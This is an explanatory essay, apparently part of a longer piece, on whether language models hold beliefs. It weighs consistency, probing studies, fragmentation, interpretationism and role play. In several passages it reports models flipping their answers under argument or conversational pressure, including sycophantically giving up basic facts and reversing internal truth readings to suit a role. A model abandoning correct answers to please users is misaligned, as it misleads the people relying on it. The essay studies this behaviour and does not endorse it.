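Deference to users can't be the only reason that models abandon their answers. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven leading models arguments against their answers to exam questions, without any user expressing disagreement. Individual models changed between 17.5% and 97.3% of their answers. Every model changed its answers more often when the prompt presented the opposing argument as the model's own, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Gemma likewise favored its own answers. Cognitive dissonance might explain this preference in people, but neither experiment tested why the models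 show it.

### Is there a stable belief behind the answers?

The man with ten considerations about the airport gives varying answers even though the balance of his considerations stays the same. Researchers use probes to look for something similar in models. A probe is a small program trained on the activations a model produces when it processes statements that the researchers know to be true or false. It can then classify new statements as true or false from the activations alone.

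Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, judged what their probes found by four criteria from Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*:

- **Accuracy:** the probe should distinguish true statements from false ones. In large models, it did this well.
- **Use:** changing the activations that the probe reads should change what the model does. It reliably did.
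- **Coherence:** the readings should fit together, so that a statement and its denial don't both come out as likely. They did so only moderately well.
- **Uniformity:** the same probe should work across different subjects. It did when the researchers trained it on varied data.

Large models have inner states that distinguish true from false and affect behavior. But these states are only moderately coherent, so models' contradictions can't all come from misreporting perfectly coherent beliefs.

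The second criterion matters because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports such a case in OLMo 2 1B, a small model working on an artificial prediction task. A probe could read the correct belief from the model's activations, but replacing those activations didn't change its predictions.

A stable belief should also hold when the context changes. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that putting an irrelevant sentence before a statement often changed the probe's reading in Llama 2 and OLMo models.

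*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B with longer texts. The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of every real answer. The probe's readings reversed too, so the probe may have been detecting the expected answer rather than the true one. The researchers then trained a new probe that stayed accurate under this instruction, and replayed conversations in which a chatbot came to claim that it was conscious or had divine powers.

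The new probe's readings for general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same, but its readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so it rated false answers as true. This happened even though Gemma hadn't written the chatbot's lines. A clearly labelled science fiction story had a much weaker effect. The researchers suggest that the model takes on the role the conversation gives it, and that its activations then reflect what is true for that role.

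A model can therefore have a fairly stable inner state for general facts while its answers on the topic of a conversation change. But when it gives in on that topic, its inner state may change too. Researchers have no comparable probe for a person's opinions, so they can only infer from what people say whether a steady balance of considerations underlies their changing answers.

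## Is the difference one of degree or of kind?

Some people remember their appointments better than others, which is a difference of degree. A person and a diary differ in kind, because a diary doesn't remember anything, even if every appointment is in it. A diary with two incompatible entries for noon on Tuesday isn't confused, because it has no beliefs.

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model that contradicts itself is more like a forgetful person or a diary with conflicting entries. The contradictions alone can't settle this, since people contradict themselves too. It matters more whether we can predict some of a model's answers from others, and whether the model corrects contradictions once they are noticed. Capable models' answers are now fairly predictable on some tasks, but their corrections usually last only until the conversation ends.

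### The argument from inconsistency

The simplest argument against belief in models goes like this:

1. Anything that has beliefs gives consistent answers.
2. Language models often give inconsistent answers.
3. So language models have no beliefs.

People contradict themselves too, which is the usual reply to the argument that models lack beliefs because they are inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also turn vague beliefs into numbers and actions imperfectly, and that their answers can depend on how someone asks. The students who misjudged the probabilities about Linda still had beliefs, so having beliefs does not require consistency.

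This reply defeats any demand for full consistency, but a critic can ask for less:

1. Anything that has beliefs reaches some minimum level of consistency.
2. People reach that level, and language models don't.
3. So language models have no beliefs.

Listing people's contradictions doesn't answer this version of the argument, because we still need to know how much contradiction is too much. Learner drivers can pass a test despite a few small mistakes, but it doesn't follow that every learner who makes mistakes should pass.

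*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a more cautious argument, which treats each failure only as evidence. Suppose a student does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor should become less confident that the student understands arithmetic, because he may have memorised her questions. If a model fails when someone slightly alters a question, we should likewise become less confident that understanding explains its earlier success.

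They reply that a failure is weak evidence if something else explains it. Models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. People also make predictable mistakes about things they know. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. Early and small models often made the same mistake.

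This reply works best for errors that people and models share. It is less convincing when a model reverses a moral choice because the options have been relabeled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". That reversal may have an equally innocent explanation, but defenders of models would have to find it.

### How much consistency does belief require?

Donald Davidson argued that we can work out what someone believes only by assuming that most of her beliefs are true and fit together. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Suppose a woman says "the bank is closed" while she watches customers go in and out, then goes in herself to deposit a cheque. We would probably conclude that she means something unusual by "closed", or is talking about another bank. If nothing she said or did fitted together under any interpretation, we would have no grounds for saying she believed one thing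 rather than another.

Davidson thought that a creature whose behavior fits no coherent pattern has no beliefs at all. But he accepted that people who are mostly rational can sometimes be irrational, and in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) he suggested that a mind can have partly separate divisions.

The principle of charity doesn't specify how much coherence is enough. Christopher Cherniak gave a more definite answer in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). On his view, a believer must draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from its beliefs and sometimes remove contradictions among them, but it need not do either every time.

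No person or computer could check a large set of beliefs for consistency by listing every combination of true and false for the statements in it. With 138 independent statements, there are 2¹³⁸ combinations, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Even a computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe.

Capable models seem to meet Cherniak's standard within a conversation, at least some of the time. They draw many correct conclusions, and Gemma 3 12B usually dropped a wrong answer to an easy question even when the prompt presented that answer as the model's own. Whether models also meet the standard across conversations depends on whether a model counts as the same believer in each one.

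### Beliefs in separate compartments

David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), used himself as an example of an inconsistent believer. He had once believed three things about the town where he worked:

- Nassau Street ran roughly east–west.
- The railway nearby ran roughly north–south.
- The street and the railway were roughly parallel.

He used "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees, so the first two beliefs put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart, which contradicts the third.

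Lewis explained this by fragmentation, the view that a mind holds several separate bodies of belief, each active only in some situations. His belief about the street's direction was in one fragment and his belief about the railway's was in another. Both fragments included the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and at first he didn't use them together. When he did, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

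Fragmentation also explains why a contradiction does so little damage. In standard logic, anything at all follows from one:

1. Nassau Street runs east–west.
2. So either Nassau Street runs east–west or the Moon is made of cheese.
3. Nassau Street does not run east–west.
4. So the Moon is made of cheese.

Each step is valid, but the argument combines premises from different fragments, so someone who uses one fragment at a time never reaches the conclusion about the cheese.

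Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, turn this idea into a way of describing a mind. They list the situations a person might be in and the information she can use in each. One of their examples is a witness to a crime:

| Situation | What the witness can use |
|---|---|
| Picking the criminal out of a line-up | He had a thin, bearded face |
| Helping an artist to sketch him | He had a fat, beardless face |

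The witness is confident about the beard both times, so she isn't unsure about it. Saying that she believes both descriptions leaves out when she acts on each. The same would be true of a second witness who picked beardless men from line-ups and described a bearded man to the artist.

Such tables can also describe ordinary lapses of memory. Jack can immediately say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't name her. Most English speakers can spell "dreamt" but struggle to think of a word that ends in "mt".

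Elga and Rayo's tables don't describe what goes on inside the head, so we can draw one up for a model too. In tests by Filbry and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B gave much more coherent probabilities when related questions were in the same chat. Similarly, Lewis's beliefs became more coherent when he thought about the street and the railway together.

A table with a separate row for every question can fit any behavior, so a critic can object that talk of fragments then only redescribes the inconsistency. Elga and Rayo therefore want enough rows to capture what a person does, but few enough to show a pattern. The objection is much weaker if a short table also predicts answers to new questions.

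This suggests that being predictable from a few rows is a better minimum standard than having few contradictions. The witness contradicts herself, but two rows are enough to predict what she will do. If a model needed a new row for every change of label or layout, it would be hard to say what it believed, even if people had found few outright contradictions.

A fragmented mind may even have advantages. Andy Egan suggested in 2008 that creatures like us may need one, because we immediately believe what we seem to see, and our senses sometimes mislead us. If you woke up and mistook a coat on the door for a burglar, and your mind were perfectly unified, you would at once stop believing that you had locked the house. In a fragmented mind that belief can survive and may help you realise your mistake.

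Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum defend fragmentation as a psychological account of how people store beliefs. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) acknowledges that it is still unclear how to construct such accounts and what rationality requires of a fragmented believer.

### Belief as whatever predicts behavior

According to interpretationism, having beliefs is just being predictable in the right way. In a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by assuming that it is rational and has them. For example, you can predict that your neighbor will take an umbrella by assuming that she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. On this view, if predictions like this work for a model, the model has beliefs too.

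Smolin and Wilder's tests, which infer one latent belief from many answers, measure how well such predictions work. In their hardest test, they predicted decisions of a kind they hadn't used to fit their formula, on a subject they hadn't used either. The formula was

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

where z is the latent belief and τ is how likely something must be before the instructions call for a yes. The same α and β had to work for every form of the decision, whether the model read a threshold, a bet or a list of costs.

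The predictions remained very accurate for the most capable models, with a concordance close to 1, but were much worse for weaker models. On these tasks, a short description is enough to predict the best models' decisions. But each task was a single decision about whether something was true, which is a small part of what people use beliefs for.

The phrase "sufficiently well" is open to dispute. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying it wants the room at 20 degrees, but few people think it actually wants anything. Interpretationists can reply that the thermostat's behavior has a much simpler explanation. Nobody has an equally simple explanation of everything a large model does, though there may be one for a narrow task such as estimating the risk of kidney disease.

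In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models have beliefs. They start from everyday descriptions, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. They reason that answering a question correctly usually involves knowing the answer, and that knowing something involves believing it. They also argue that a model's mistakes don't count against its having beliefs any more than a person's mistakes do.

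Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reject this kind of quick inference from information to belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow has no beliefs about them. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a model, unlike snow, answers questions. But a sceptic will doubt that a model does so in the full sense, so this everyday description can't settle alone whether it has beliefs.

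Grzankowski and colleagues make a weaker claim, that it is reasonable to treat something as having a mind if it behaves as though it does, unless we have a particular reason not to. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which you write to a pen-pal all your life and never doubt that there is a mind behind the letters. They apply this reasoning to beliefs and desires, but are more cautious about conscious experience. They also don't claim that a model's beliefs work as ours do. One difference is that a lifelong pen-pal remembers your earlier letters, while a new instance of a model does not.

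### Do standards of coherence apply to models at all?

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether language models are like people, who ought to be coherent even when they aren't, or like toasters. They call a toaster arational rather than irrational because nothing requires it to be rational.

Hofweber and colleagues' answer depends on what would count as a fault. Something has gone wrong if you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, but not if you only imagine it. They conclude that a mental state is a belief only if it is supposed to be true.

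In their view, a model that has only learned to predict text doesn't have states like that. It is trained to match the text, which contains many falsehoods and contradictions. If half the books place a village in Norway and half in Sweden, the best prediction gives each country a probability of one half. People sometimes have conflicting evidence too, but they are trying to describe a world in which the village is in only one place.

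This would be a difference in kind, but Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can remove it. When developers reward a model for true answers, its internal states acquire the function of being true. They conclude that such a model ought to be coherent just as we ought to be, so a contradiction in a chatbot is a real failing. Human raters, however, reward what they believe to be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their argument, and sycophancy widens it.

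Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to define how strongly a model believes something:

strength of belief = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

Here P(agree) is the total probability that the model answers the question with "yes", "sure" or something similar, and P(disagree) is the total probability that it answers with "no" or something similar. If a model has a 60% chance of agreeing, a 20% chance of disagreeing and a 20% chance of avoiding the question, its strength of belief is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

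They then use a proof by the philosopher James Joyce (1998) to explain why these numbers should be coherent. A common measure of error, the Brier score, takes the distance between each probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it, and adds up the results. Suppose a model gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 60% chance. Taking 15 points off each makes them add up to 100%, and reduces the error whatever the weather does:

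| | Rain 70%, no rain 60% | Rain 55%, no rain 45% |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| It stays dry | 0.650 | 0.605 |

Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with smaller errors however things turn out. Any person or model that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. But the proof applies equally to a spreadsheet of weather forecasts, so it doesn't show that whatever produces the probabilities has beliefs.

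Hofweber and colleagues don't think that standards for revising beliefs over time apply to models yet, because it is unclear what counts as a model's evidence. Their argument is harder to accept for a model that searches the web and changes its answer after reading the results.

They also point out that a contradiction in a trained model is ambiguous, because the model may have failed to be coherent or may have accurately copied incoherent text. Training a model on text with a known amount of contradiction can help show which happened. According to Hofweber and colleagues, a companion study by Peter Hase and others (2024) did this with partly artificial text, and the model's probabilities appeared to follow the amount of contradiction in it. This gives some support to the idea that models inherit contradictions from their training text.

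### Thinking without being rational

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue for a difference in kind from the nature of thought:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models don't think.

Both premises can be true if models don't think, even though they seem contradictory. By "rational", Stoljar and Zhang mean responding correctly to evidence, at least most of the time. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) explains that Stoljar and Zhang believe a model would fail at this because its evidence is only about words. It may have evidence that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is", but a conclusion about the city would require evidence about the city.

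Greater consistency would not answer Stoljar and Zhang's argument, because a model that never contradicted itself would still be responding to patterns in words rather than to evidence about the world. A more direct objection is that these patterns can be such evidence. Most people who wrote "the capital of France is Paris" knew where the French government sits, so the pattern in their words is evidence that Paris is the capital.

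Gottlieb and colleagues instead attack the claim that thinkers must be rational, arguing that a bad inference is still an inference. Someone might know that rain makes the street wet, see that the street is wet, and conclude that it must have rained. This is a mistake, because a street cleaner may have wet the street, but the person is clearly thinking. By the same argument, a model that reasoned badly would still be thinking.

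Their examples show that thinkers can make mistakes, but not that a thinker could get every inference wrong, which is the case Stoljar and Zhang have in mind. If something never responded correctly to evidence, they say, it would be better to conclude that it wasn't thinking. Davidson would probably agree.

Gottlieb and colleagues themselves defend a difference in kind, arguing that if models think at all, they probably only associate one thing with another. Good reasons can change an inference, but they do little to change an association. If you get sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, the smell may make you feel ill for years, even after you learn that someone had poisoned that plate. Associations change through new experience, such as hearing a bell many times without getting the food that used to follow it.

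They then compare this with the ways of changing a model:

- **More training on text:** a model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will switch to "peacefully" after reading enough ordinary text. This is like hearing the bell without the food.
- **Training on ratings:** a model stops telling users that their questions are stupid after raters have marked such replies down. This is like a dog that stays in the yard because it gets a shock whenever it leaves.
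- **Changing the temperature:** this is more like tampering with a brain than like giving it a reason or an experience, so it tells us little.
- **Talking to the model:** this is the difficult case.

If a user tells a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas, the model may stop calling it the capital of Texas, and so appears to have responded to a reason. Models can also pick up rules from a prompt. After reading that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like association.

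They reply that a model's beliefs are in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. What the user says about Baltimore therefore never becomes one of the model's beliefs, and it can't be the model's reason for anything unless the model believes it.

This argument assumes that the believer is the set of weights. If the believer is instead an instance, which includes the text in its context window, it can gain a belief while the weights stay the same. Gottlieb and colleagues mention this distinction in a footnote and hope that nothing depends on it, but their argument about conversation depends on it.

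### Who is the believer?

David Chalmers (2025) and Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin (2026) are among the philosophers who have discussed what a model's beliefs would belong to. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that a certain mushroom is edible and tells another that it is poisonous. Whether anyone has contradicted themselves depends on who the believer is:

| If the believer is | Then |
|---|---|
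| The model (one set of weights) | One believer has contradicted itself |
| The instance (the weights with one particular text) | Two believers disagree |
| The character that the model is playing | It depends on whether both users met the same character |

Neither of the first two options works for every purpose. If the weights are the believer, a model contradicts itself whenever two users give it different evidence and it responds sensibly to both. If each instance is a separate believer, consistency is very easy to achieve, because a believer that exists for a single answer has little chance to contradict itself.

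Smolin and Wilder measured how much instances of the same model differ. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 a case, such as a player who might be the werewolf, and had each model reason about it five separate times without asking for a number. They then had copies of the model continue from each piece of reasoning and asked each copy for a probability, which produced 25 answers for each of 30 cases in each subject.

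If the reasoning made no difference, copies that shared it would agree with one another no more than copies that didn't. The researchers calculated the share of the variation that came from the reasoning:

share = variation between branches / (variation between branches + variation within them)

A branch here is a group of copies with the same reasoning, and variation means variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the branches' averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and so do the answers within each branch, then differences between branches account for 100/(100 + 100), or half, of the variation. In the actual results, typically about half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case came from which reasoning text it happened to write.

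Smolin and Wilder also used some of a model's answers to predict others. Predictions were usually better, sometimes much better, when all the answers came from the same branch. But answers from one branch still helped predict answers from another. Instances of a model seem to start from similar beliefs and then diverge as they reason.

"Half" refers only to differences among a model's answers about the same kidney disease case. A model's answers also differ between patients for good reasons, and the figure doesn't count those differences. The result comes from two models, neither among the strongest of 2026, and no people took the test. People's answers may also depend on what comes to mind first, so this kind of variation isn't enough to show a difference in kind between people and models.

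### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, describe chatbots as playing characters. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. If the user asks at the end what the object was and regenerates the reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, all of them compatible with its earlier answers. A person who plays fairly has one object in mind from the start, whereas the model never settled on one.

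On this view, a chatbot that contradicts itself across two conversations is a little like an actor who plays a priest on Monday and an atheist on Tuesday. Nobody would call the actor inconsistent. But the actor has her own opinions about God, and Shanahan and colleagues don't think a model has anything similar behind its characters.

The game is weaker evidence about models that reason before they answer. Such a model can write "a violin" in its chain of thought, and the object is then fixed as long as that text stays in the context window. Instances given no role also agree with each other to some extent, as in the branching experiment. A defender of the role-play view can answer that training gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant, which it plays unless the conversation suggests another. But a character that gave the same answers in nearly every conversation would be a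 fairly good candidate for something that has beliefs.

Evidence from inside models only partly fits the role-play view. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, Gemma's internal states matched the character on the conversation's topic but not on general facts.

### Being held to your word

If a colleague promises on Monday to support your plan, then speaks against it on Wednesday, you can remind him of what he said. He may be embarrassed, and he will have to explain himself, apologise or change his position again. People also repair contradictions that nobody else has noticed. Lewis did this with his beliefs about Nassau Street, and he still held his new view when he wrote about it.

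A model can repair a contradiction too, if both statements are in its context window, but the repair normally ends with the conversation. The next instance has the same weights and may make the same mistake. It can't learn from the earlier correction, and it has no access to the promise the user wants it to keep.

This is a large difference, but it doesn't show that models lack beliefs. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories. If you had shown him a contradiction in the morning, he would probably have forgotten it by lunchtime. Yet he still had many beliefs, including some about his childhood. So having beliefs doesn't require remembering corrections to them, though it would be unfair to hold Molaison to a promise he couldn't remember making.

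Developers can also reduce the difference by saving notes from earlier conversations and adding them to the context window of later ones. An instance that reads the note "I told this user that the mushroom is poisonous" is like someone with a poor memory who keeps a careful notebook. Lasting memory therefore seems to be a matter of degree.

### Evidence that would favor each side

The two views lead to different expectations about several things that researchers can observe:

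| What to observe | Result that favors a difference in degree | Result that favors a difference in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new answers | A few beliefs predict a model's answers about as well as they predict a person's | Every change of label or format needs its own rule, even in the strongest models |
| Giving reasons | Good reasons change the answer more than bad ones, and related answers change too | Good and bad reasons work equally well, or only the answer under discussion changes |
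| Pointing out a contradiction | The model keeps the better-supported answer and, if it has notes, still does so later | The model keeps whichever answer the user seems to prefer |
| Changing the role | Most answers outside the role stay the same | No answers stay the same |

The existing results are mixed. Smolin and Wilder's predictions for the strongest models favor a difference in degree, though nobody has given their questions to people. The conversations in which newer models eventually gave up basic facts, without hearing any evidence against them, fit a difference in kind better. But some of Asch's participants also came to doubt what they could plainly see, so this test also needs a human comparison under the same pressure.

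The observations would matter most to interpretationists, who think belief is a matter of how well such predictions work. They would matter much less to Stoljar and Zhang, because on their view a model could produce every result in the middle column and still have evidence only about words.
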